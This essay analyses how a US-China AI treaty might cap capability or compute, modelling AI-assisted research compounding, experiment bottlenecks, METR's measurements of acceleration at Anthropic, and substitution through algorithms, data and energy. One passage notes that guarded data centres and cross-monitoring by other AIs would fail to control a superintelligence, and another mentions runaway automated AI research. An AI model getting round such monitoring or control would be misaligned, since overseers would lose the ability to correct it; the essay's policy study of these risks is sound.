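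Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out in full, limits capability directly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written by some of the same people, describes pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level get built. Under Plan A, both governments allow the next level at the same moment.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario, gives the timetable. The two countries make their deal in 2029 and pause all new training. Development restarts in 2030, and AI capabilities stay within the human range for five years. In 2035, when AI equals or surpasses the top human experts in every field, both countries stop again. In 2040, they cautiously resume development towards superintelligence.

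Plan A sets its ceiling at that level on the view that people could still control such AIs even without fully trusting them. Astral Codex Ten explains that companies would keep them in guarded data centres, with AIs from other companies and countries monitoring them. These precautions would fail against a superintelligence. Plan A's ceiling, like the draft treaty's limit, is therefore based on a judgement about losing control of AI, not on whether AIs as good as the best weapons designers could give one country a decisive advantage over the other.

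Plan A does better than the draft treaty on the smooth curve because it makes nearly all AI research public and expects dozens of companies in many countries to catch up. Both states would then be at the ceiling, as in the last row of the table of curves.

### Where the decisive level lies

Nobody knows where to put the step. Let the decisive level be equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 110 on the invented scale, instead of at exactly 80. With the leader at 60 and the follower at 40, there is a one in six chance that the leader alone has passed it. The follower then has to expect a shift of

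0.02 + 0.4/6 ≈ 0.087

which is more than the 0.05 that fighting costs. Between 50 and 110, every extra point of capability makes it a little likelier that the leader has crossed the line. To a government that doesn't know where the step is, it looks like a slope.

A safety margin solves this problem. If the cap is at 50, the leader can't have passed the decisive level, and a lead of 20 points is worth 0.02 again. But the margin rules out useful AI as well as dangerous AI, and the two governments may disagree about how large it needs to be. China would want a larger margin as long as the United States was the country likely to pass the decisive level first.

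A very low ceiling also makes a small violation more valuable. In the discussion of Plan A, one of its authors said that a hidden project with 100,000 chips wouldn't bring much advantage while the rest of the world is using expert-level AI, but might after a long shutdown. A critic replied that espionage would probably expose the project, and that governments frightened enough to dismantle their chip industries wouldn't want to run one.

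### Ten copies for every one

Countries with equally capable models can still have unequal forces if one has more chips to run them. A training run of 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit, would take 1,000 H100s about 12 days at half their peak speed. A follower with 1 million H100-equivalents could do that with a thousandth of its stock, so it could easily match the leader's new models under the limit. Both countries would then use nearly all their chips to run models, and a leader with 10 million could run ten copies for every one the follower ran.

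How useful those copies are depends on the ceiling. Ten mediocre assistants may be little better than one at designing a missile interceptor, because none of them can do the hard parts, but ten top experts can divide the work. In the earlier example of a weapons programme, dividing the work cut the time by more than half. Plan A's ceiling is therefore high enough for the compute ratio to matter a great deal. Hamamoto reports that in the scenario the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, about 3,000 times ChinaTalk's estimate of the present stock.

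Scher and colleagues put no cap on running existing models, but they admit that limits on training would no longer be enough once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could do a substantial part of AI research. Governments would then also need to control how people use models, which would take more intrusive inspections. Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared only months after they published the draft, and a government worried about cyberattack could reasonably say that those controls were already needed.

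A limit on total compute addresses this difficulty directly, because it limits the number of copies. Plan A includes something similar, with countries capping and trading compute to hold their economic growth to one doubling a year. But someone then has to decide how large each country's share is. A capability ceiling was appealing because the two governments could agree to it without setting the ratio of their compute, which they can't do if the ceiling is high.

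The two countries might limit weapons instead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could enforce treaty rules themselves, includes the option of states holding their overall military capabilities at roughly today's level. The leader could still use its extra AI copies to design new weapons, but it couldn't build them in large numbers without getting caught, because factories, ships and missiles are fairly easy to count. This works only for advantages that need new hardware. Better hacking, strategy or persuasion might not need any, and extra copies can do that work straight away.

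Another reason to limit total compute is that a violator can catch up faster as compute grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause like Plan A's in which capability stays fixed while compute doubles every six months. The follower starts six months behind. If it broke the agreement at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but after two years it would need less than six months. The leader has less and less time to react, so deterring a violation takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

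With Gan's illustrative numbers, this happens after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring is half as expensive, whereas Plan A's pause lasts five years. If the two countries have equally capable AI, as Plan A intends, Gan finds that the agreement holds only when a violator would need a lead of about seven months to gain a decisive advantage. These numbers depend on assumed payoffs and aren't a forecast, but the mechanism is convincing. A cap that was safely below the decisive level when there were few chips becomes easier to exceed as chips accumulate.

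### Methods that outrun the limit

A fixed limit on computation also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 operations would reach a capability that takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. The 16 unmonitored chips that now need two years to match a 10^24 run would reach the same capability in 27 days. A single advance can also bring a large drop. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

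Besides restricting research, the draft treaty slows algorithmic progress by letting inspectors refuse any monitored run that uses a technique outside an approved list. Plan A also tries to hold back better algorithms. It favours progress through larger training runs, arguing that a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. The drawback is that the extra data centres can also run more copies of an AI.

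Capability tests would deal with better methods more directly, because they measure what a model can do no matter how little computation went into it. Plan A can't work without them. They would also help to find the decisive level, if the testers knew which skills to look for. But a state that wants a stronger model has a strong incentive to make it look weak, and the paper on treaty-enforcing chips warns that the tests would have to withstand determined cheating, which would be technically very hard. Testing a model also doesn't measure how many copies of it a country can run.

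That leaves regular revision, which keeps a limit on computation up to date as methods improve. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can tighten a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto approval. Washington might well veto a tighter limit, because the country with ten times as many copies gains more when better methods improve every permitted model. Under Plan A, Beijing could refuse to raise the ceiling until it had more chips.

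## Whether a small compute lead grows through AI-assisted research

Copies of an AI can do AI research in addition to designing weapons. If they find better training methods, the next models will be better researchers, and the state with more chips can run more copies of each new model. The gap in capability could then keep growing even if a treaty held the compute ratio constant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on this possibility: "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The state with less compute might therefore refuse a treaty that fixed the ratio at 5:1 for ten years, even if it could accept that ratio today.

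### A simple law with three cases

Let A be the quality of a state's algorithms, meaning how much capability they get from a given amount of compute, and let C be the compute it uses for AI research. Suppose that A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × C^e × A^b

where θ is a constant, the same for both states. The exponent e measures how much extra compute speeds up research. If e is 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed, and if e is 0.5, it raises the speed by 41%. The exponent b combines two opposing effects. Better algorithms make AI researchers more productive, but each discovery also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

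(dA/dt)/A = θ × C^e × A^(b−1)

With fixed compute, growth slows as algorithms improve if b is below 1, stays constant if b is 1, and speeds up if b is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the same three regimes for a single developer. The cases for two states, each with its own C, are as follows.

When b is below 1, the solution is

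A^(1−b) = A₀^(1−b) + (1−b) × θ × C^e × t

The starting quality A₀ matters less and less as time passes, so the ratio between the two states settles at

A₁/A₂ = (C₁/C₂)^(e/(1−b))

If e and b are both 0.5, the exponent is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so the algorithm ratio ends up equal to the compute ratio. This table assumes that both states start with equally good algorithms and that the follower's algorithms initially improve at a rate of 100% a year.

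| Compute ratio | Algorithm ratio after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2:1 | 1.5:1 | 1.7:1 | 1.8:1 | 2:1 |
| 10:1 | 4.3:1 | 6.5:1 | 7.9:1 | 10:1 |

The gap in algorithms stops growing, but it multiplies the gap in chips. A model's capability depends roughly on effective compute, which is algorithm quality multiplied by the compute used in training. A leader with twice the chips and algorithms twice as good has four times the effective compute, and a leader with ten times the chips and algorithms ten times as good has 100 times.

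A treaty that limited both countries' training runs to the same size would remove only the part of a lead that comes from chips. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, algorithms ten times as good are worth about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. That is nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8.

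When b equals 1, each state's algorithms improve at a constant rate, but the leader's rate is higher, so the ratio of the leader's algorithm quality to the follower's grows exponentially. If e is 0.5 and the leader has ten times the compute, its growth rate is about 3.2 times the follower's. If the follower's algorithms double in quality every year, the ratio reaches about 1,800:1 after five years. If the leader has twice the compute, the ratio reaches about 4:1 over the same period.

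When b is above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time under the formula. This can't happen, so in practice progress would accelerate until something the formula leaves out limits it. With b at 1.5, e at 0.5 and the same starting pace as in the table, the follower's A would reach infinity after two years. A leader with twice the compute would get there after 17 months, and one with ten times the compute after less than eight. When the leader with ten times the compute got there, the follower's algorithms would be only about twice as good as at the start.

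A follower can have good reason to worry even if b stays below 1. With b at 0.9 and e at 0.5, a 10:1 compute ratio leads to an algorithm ratio of about 1,500:1 after ten years, and that ratio keeps rising toward 100,000:1.

### Whether experiments hold research back

Copies of an AI can do the thinking in research, but testing ideas requires training models, which takes chips. If compute for experiments is scarce, extra copies may only add more untested ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to the final training of released models.

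Much depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for instance by designing them better. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if enough thinking can make up for scarce compute and below 1 if it can't. They got 2.58 with one model and −0.10 with another. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

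The two models support different interpretations of the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But frontier models also grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't do without those experiments. Neither estimate is firm, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and had to assume that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year.

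Their equations can be rewritten in the form of the simple law if AI can do everything a human researcher does. If the leader also has the same advantage in compute for experiments as in compute for running AI researchers, then e is the same whichever side is right, and only b changes. The values below are invented, with e set to 0.5 throughout.

| How thinking and experiments combine | b | Algorithm ratio from 2:1 in compute | Algorithm ratio from 10:1 in compute |
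| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking can replace experiments | 0.75 | 4:1 | 100:1 |
| In between, with equal weights | 0.5 | 2:1 | 10:1 |
| Thinking can't replace experiments | 0.25 | 1.6:1 | 4.6:1 |

A shortage of experiments makes runaway progress much less likely, but the state with more chips still has an advantage because it can run more experiments. Even without an intelligence explosion, a 10:1 compute ratio is likely to produce a sizeable gap in algorithms.

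A cap on training runs could even widen that gap. Whitfill and Wu's second model measures experiments relative to the size of the frontier training run. In that model, a leader with ten times the compute can run no more near-frontier experiments than the follower if its training runs are also ten times as large, but it can run ten times as many if a treaty holds both states' training runs to the same size.

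Cunningham and colleagues think AI doesn't yet speed up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. By their rough calculation, each additional point on the Epoch index would have to raise research output by at least 15%, but recently each point has raised it by about 9%. The 9% estimate is probably too high, because it relies on Anthropic engineers' own reports that Claude made them four times as productive. But Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising.

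The same numbers give a rough value for the exponent in the long-run ratio. If compute accounts for half of research output and both states have equally many human researchers, the exponent is

0.5 / (1 − 0.09 × 6.5) ≈ 1.2

where 6.5 is the number of index points gained each time effective compute grows about 2.7-fold. A 10:1 compute ratio would then lead to algorithms about 16 times as good. If each point added 12% to research output instead of 9%, they would be nearly 190 times as good, although progress would still not be self-sustaining. The follower's prospects thus depend heavily on a number that nobody has measured well.

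Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, comes closer to predicting a runaway. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research each chip yields on those tasks. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of cumulative research has to produce more than one doubling of AI's research capacity on both measures. He estimates 3.45 doublings for the share of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for research per chip (0.45 to 2.52). The slower of the two sets the pace, so his central estimate of b is just above 1. Progress ran away in 49% of his simulations.

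However, Tadepalli deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. His 49% chance of a runaway applies only if AI researchers can always test their ideas, so the chance would be lower if Whitfill and Wu's second model is right.

Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the training process than others. For example, if the code that runs on the chips already reaches half their top speed, AI can at most double the code's speed. A temporary speedup could still matter a great deal if it lasted long enough for the leader to gain a decisive advantage over its rival.

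### Measurements from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

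Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

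Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. Capability also grows through training compute, which hadn't accelerated, so she infers that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. If experiments and labour matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so researchers must have become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten times because the easiest ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

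None of this evidence measures e. Estimating e requires comparing developers that differ in compute but are otherwise similar, and METR compared one company with its own past. Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter equally, so her calculation can't test that assumption. The staff's reports are consistent with her result, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

The doubling doesn't show that b is above 1 either, because a year of faster progress could also happen with b below 1. In that case, a one-time improvement such as better coding agents can double the pace of progress, which then slows again as ideas get harder to find. If b is above 1, the pace keeps rising even when a company adds no chips or staff. Laboratories have also moved compute from other uses to AI systems that do research. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to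 internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth can't continue for long, because the share can't exceed 100%.

METR's result counts against the strictest form of the bottleneck argument. If thinking couldn't replace experiments at all, AI researchers could hardly have sped up progress this much unless Anthropic also ran many more experiments or chose them much better. It may have done so, since METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

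Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

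The 26% figure is a share of tasks and doesn't measure how much AI sped up the work. If those tasks had taken no time and everything else had gone on as before, the work would have been only about 1.35 times as fast, assuming that all tasks used to take equally long. The rise since February does suggest that AI is quickly taking over more kinds of research. In Tadepalli's model, though, that side of the feedback is probably fast enough already. The uncertain part is how much research each chip yields, and Anthropic's figure provides little evidence about that.

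In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July. If a company and outside experts with access to its private data can disagree about this, the Chinese government, with less information, is unlikely to know whether American research has begun to accelerate. Beijing may prefer to assume that it has.

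### Copying the leader's methods

The simple law assumes that each state benefits only from its own discoveries, but methods spread through publications, hiring and theft. If the follower always has the methods that the leader had six months earlier, the algorithm ratio can't exceed the leader's improvement over six months, whatever the compute ratio. If algorithms get three times as good each year, that limit is √3, or about 1.7:1, however long the treaty lasts.

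If the follower copies the leader's algorithms after a fixed delay, the gap between them widens as the leader speeds up. At twice the pace, algorithms get nine times as good in a year, so a six-month delay can leave the leader's algorithms three times as good as the follower's. At ten times the pace, the same delay can leave them about 240 times as good. Diffusion therefore limits the gap well only if progress compounds slowly or copying speeds up too.

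A small compute lead might grow through AI-assisted research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company would probably build an AI in 2027 that could replace its human researchers. They think China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the finished model. If China stole the model, it could start using it at once, but would still have fewer chips to run it on.

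Copying a method helps a follower less if the method works well only with more chips than the follower has. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that recent algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. If Washington has accepted a cap on American chips, it also has a reason to stop leaks, because better methods may then be its main remaining advantage. Beijing would have to consider whether the diffusion of methods it relies on would continue under the treaty.

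### Limits on research compute

A treaty could instead limit the compute each state uses for AI research, both for experiments and for running the AI copies that act as researchers. If both states have the same allowance, C₁ equals C₂ in the law, so with b below 1 their algorithms become equally good over time, even if the leader has ten times as many chips for everything else. Cutting both states' research compute by the same percentage would only slow the process, because the ratio between them, and so the long-run gap in their algorithms, would stay the same.

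Suppose a follower will tolerate a leader with up to ten times its effective compute, and that e and b are both 0.5. The highest compute ratio it could accept for a lasting treaty is then:

| What offsets compounding | Highest acceptable compute ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3.2:1 |
| Copying after six months, algorithms three times as good each year | 5.8:1 |
| Copying after six months, algorithms nine times as good each year | 3.3:1 |
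| Equal allowances for research compute | 10:1 |

If b is 1 or more and nothing offsets compounding, a follower could accept an unequal ratio only for a limited time. With b at 1, e at 0.5 and the follower's algorithms doubling each year, a 2:1 ratio would stay within the follower's tolerance for about five and a half years, and a 5:1 ratio for less than ten months.

One possible bargain is to give both countries equal compute allowances for research, while the United States keeps most of its lead in total compute. The allowances would have to be small, because a large one would use up much of the follower's stock and little of the leader's, like the training run of 500,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example. With allowances of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, a leader with 10 million would have 11 times as much left for other work as a follower with 1 million.

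Equal allowances also can't make up for a head start if b is above 1. With b at 1.5 and equal compute, a state whose algorithms start out 10% better reaches the runaway point about five weeks before its rival, at the pace assumed earlier. The gap grows very large in those last weeks. To prevent this, the two governments would have to stop automated research, or cut it so far that neither state would reach the runaway point before the treaty expired.

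Limits on AI-assisted research would also be hard to enforce, because a chip running an AI researcher looks much like one serving a customer. Limits on training runs don't cover this use, and they may miss many experiments too. Whitfill and Wu consider a case in which researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run. Under the 2025 draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, such an experiment would take 10^21, a tenth of the size at which a run needs approval. The draft therefore has to rely on its separate restrictions on research.

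A training limit might still make better algorithms less valuable. In an extreme version of the scale effect that Cunningham and colleagues describe, new methods stop helping once training compute stops growing, so an equal limit on training would eventually make both states' models equally capable. They also suggest that researchers may instead have found methods suited to large runs because their companies kept building larger ones. Under a cap, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work within it, and the state with more research compute would probably find them first.

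## Whether rivalry moves to algorithms, talent, data and energy

A government barred from adding chips can use the money to hire more researchers, collect better data, build power stations or use its existing AI in more factories. Economists call this substitution, and navies did it between the world wars by building more of the types of warship that treaties did not limit. The more a state substitutes, the less accurately the capped compute ratio measures its strength.

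Substitution can happen within the training of a single model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two were about equally capable after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Yet GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to look for better training methods.

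### How a five-to-one lead could disappear

Effective compute, as before, is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a cap limits only half of the product. Let a treaty hold a leader at five times the follower's compute, and let both start with equally good methods. The leader then improves its efficiency fourfold each year and the follower improves its own sixfold. After t years the leader's effective lead is

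5 × (4/6)^t

| Years under the cap | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Effective lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5:1 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 3.3:1 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 2.2:1 |
| 3 | 64 | 216 | 1.5:1 |
| 4 | 256 | 1,296 | 1:1 |

The lead disappears in about four years, even though both sides obey the treaty and the leader still has five times as many chips. A 10:1 lead would last 5.7 years. These growth rates are illustrative, and the result depends on the difference between them. If both states improved at the same rate, the lead would stay at 5:1.

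To catch up, the follower needs methods five times as efficient as the leader's. Copying the leader would only make its methods equally efficient. The leader can also copy. If it obtained the follower's methods after six months, the follower's efficiency advantage could never exceed √6, or about 2.4, and the effective lead would stop falling at about 2:1.

### How fast methods improve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. To separate better methods from bigger training runs, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, Meta used the same methods and data for models of different sizes, so the differences between those models show how much compute alone improves capability. The yearly gain in efficiency is then

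exp(Δb / k) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

where Δb is the yearly rise in capability at fixed compute, and k is the rise from using about 2.7 times as much compute.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Llama 2 alone gives about 4 and Llama 3.1 about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues track the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rises to 9. This uncertainty is much larger than the difference between fourfold and sixfold in the worked example, so two governments could disagree for years about whether the effective lead was shrinking.

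At fixed training compute, better methods would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year on the same scale. Frontier models improved by 0.55 a year. On these figures, freezing the size of training runs would have removed a little under half of the progress.

Anthropic gives methods an even larger role. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His fellow founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders generally overestimate the figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

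Progress may also have sped up recently. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting unseen material has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain this as well as better methods, so it doesn't show how fast efficiency is now improving.

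### Whether better methods need chips

If discovering better methods takes a lot of chips, the state with fewer of them can't easily escape its disadvantage through research.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers the best evidence that algorithmic innovation often needs few chips. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. About half would have been possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer used eight older and slower Nvidia chips. Barnett infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

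He acknowledges that his figures leave out a lot of compute. They cover the experiments in each published paper, but not failed attempts, most later tests at full scale, or the secret methods of the leading American companies. The hardware behind a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and on that trend it would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A follower with 1 million H100-equivalents could still run 1,000 such projects at once, but a leader with 10 million could run 10,000. A chip shortage would reduce the number of ideas the follower could test, but it would rule out few individual ones.

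That disadvantage could be large. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With a fifth of the leader's research compute, a follower would need 3.7 times as much research labour to keep pace. In the worked example, the follower improves sixfold a year, which is about 2.6 doublings against the leader's two and would take six times the leader's labour. AI systems could supply some of this labour, but they need chips too. The example therefore describes an unusually successful follower, unless the leader puts much less effort into research.

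Tadepalli also argues that growth in research compute explains much of the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic. After accounting for that growth, he estimates that AI contributed under half of the speed-up, compared with METR's figure of 80%.

### What each country has besides chips

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, compares China with a bloc of the United States and its partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union. It covers each layer of AI, from raw materials to finished devices.

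| Layer | Rhodium Group's verdict | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw materials | China dominant | China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials |
| Energy | China leads | China could power more than twice as much data-centre capacity as the United States in 2030 |
| Semiconductors | American bloc dominant | Taiwan's TSMC has over 11 times the advanced capacity of Huawei and its chipmaking partner SMIC |
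| Data centres | American bloc dominant | American firms spent ten times as much as Chinese firms in 2025 |
| AI models | Parity | Chinese models have trailed by three to 14 months since 2023 |
| Connected devices | China dominant | China made 47% of the world's smartphone exports in 2023 |

A compute cap would restrict semiconductors and data centres, where the American side is dominant, but not raw materials, energy or devices, where China is ahead.

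China's surplus electricity is a weaker substitute for computing power than its size suggests. Rhodium Group expects China to have enough power for 280 gigawatts of data centres in 2030. But Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so 280 gigawatts of Huawei systems would do about as much computing as 110 gigawatts of Nvidia's. Extra power also doesn't increase the output of a data centre whose chips are already running at full speed. It would mainly help China fill its compute allowance with inefficient chips while American companies wait for grid connections.

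Data may be a better substitute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public methods and public data of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while changes to the models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains amount to less than a doubling each year, far below Ho and colleagues' sixfold, perhaps because the tests were small and left out reinforcement learning. Chinese companies can use public data as easily as American ones.

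A follower can also get data through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can save a great deal of compute, but it depends on access to the leader's models. Washington is already considering penalties for industrial-scale distillation.

Talent can't easily make up for a shortage of compute if DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is right. He reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China trailed the United States because it lacked compute, though he had an obvious reason to stress chips to them. Rhodium Group explains that researchers prefer laboratories where they can run more experiments, and that they learn more there. An equal ceiling, unlike a freeze at 10:1, would gradually make Chinese laboratories more attractive to researchers.

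China also tries to get more out of the AI it has. Its government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though Rhodium Group calls these targets vague. Chinese firms make up an estimated 63% of the supply chain for humanoid robots, and factories full of robots could produce wealth and useful training data. But AI agents that carry out long, complex tasks run in data centres, so a tight cap would slow their deployment too.

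Chinese companies have narrowed the gap in models even as the gap in spending widened from 5:1 in 2022 and 2023 to 10:1 in 2025, which is the clearest sign that substitution works. In one recent example, a technique in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reportedly makes training 25% more efficient, though it would take eight such gains in a year to reach a sixfold improvement. Rhodium Group also credits smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, so better Chinese methods explain only part of the progress.

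### Why substitution can reassure one side and alarm the other

An unequal cap puts the follower at a less permanent disadvantage if it can substitute other inputs for compute. Beijing could accept a 5:1 ratio more easily if it expected its own researchers and factories to make up the difference within a few years. The cap would also stop the United States from answering each Chinese advance by buying more chips.

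The same forecast would alarm Washington. A leader that wanted to keep an effective lead of at least 2:1 could accept the cap in the worked example for only about two years and three months. It might refuse even a cap that heavily favoured it in chips, or insist on a higher ratio to offset the expected loss.

But the American advantage extends beyond chips. Every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. If Kaplan is right about the importance of methods, Washington would give up less by capping chips than the compute ratio suggests. Each government might even expect to win the contest in methods, in which case both would find the same unequal cap attractive, although at least one would be wrong about winning.

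A shift to competing on algorithms also makes the cap less useful to both countries if better methods soon allow dangerous AI to be built on the permitted chips. Each country then has less reason to accept its rival's gains.

### Limiting research or sharing it

A treaty could restrict the compute that goes into research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend at most 15% of their compute on making AI more capable, with auditors checking their accounts. In their example, a company starts at 64%. Under Tadepalli's formula, cutting that share to 15% would roughly halve the speed of progress if research labour stayed the same. Larsen and Dean estimate that it would delay runaway AI research by about a year. Their proposal is for companies, but if it were applied to states, the leader would keep its advantage in research compute, as it would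 under any equal percentage limit.

The 2025 draft treaty would instead ban some kinds of research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would need such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. But researchers could move to a country that refuses inspections, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research too. Restrictions on people would also achieve much less once AI could do the research. The 2025 paper *Rethinking LLM Advancement* says that monitoring of algorithmic research is still rare, largely for political and practical reasons.

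A research ban that worked would keep the effective lead at 5:1 in the worked example. This would remove the leader's fear of losing its lead, but also the follower's hope of catching up, which may have been why the follower accepted 5:1. Beijing could reasonably ask for a better ratio in return. Strict inspections could also spread the methods they were meant to hold back, because an inspector has to understand a method to judge whether the treaty allows it. METR found some of Anthropic's secrets hard even to describe without revealing them.

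Plan A allows this and would make nearly all research public. Under its "total research transparency", anyone could see the code and experiments of frontier projects, and outsiders could pay to run experiments. Data leaving the guarded data centres would be limited to about one megabyte per second. Algorithms could still be sent out easily, but copying a finished one-terabyte model would take 12 days.

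Sharing makes both states' methods equally good, so the effective lead becomes the same as the lead in chips. If the leader had five times the chips and methods three times as good, its effective lead would drop from 15:1 to 5:1 and then stay there, but it could no longer fall behind in methods. Companies would also have less reason to invest in better algorithms, since their competitors would get the results at once. Sharing thus weakens the incentive to substitute better algorithms for chips, an incentive that a cap on chips alone would strengthen.

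The immediate loss is still a serious obstacle. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post by a METR employee who likes the idea, concedes that Washington would have to give up a large part of its lead over China and override some of the world's most powerful companies. Plan A would also shrink the American lead in compute, so Washington would have to make two concessions at once.

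But secrecy might protect algorithmic progress less than Washington hopes. The AI Futures Project guesses very roughly that 67% of this progress would leak to outsiders under total transparency, and 47% if researchers worked inside a secure area and only edited reports came out. Cutting leakage to 14% would require confining the researchers to that area with no outside contact.

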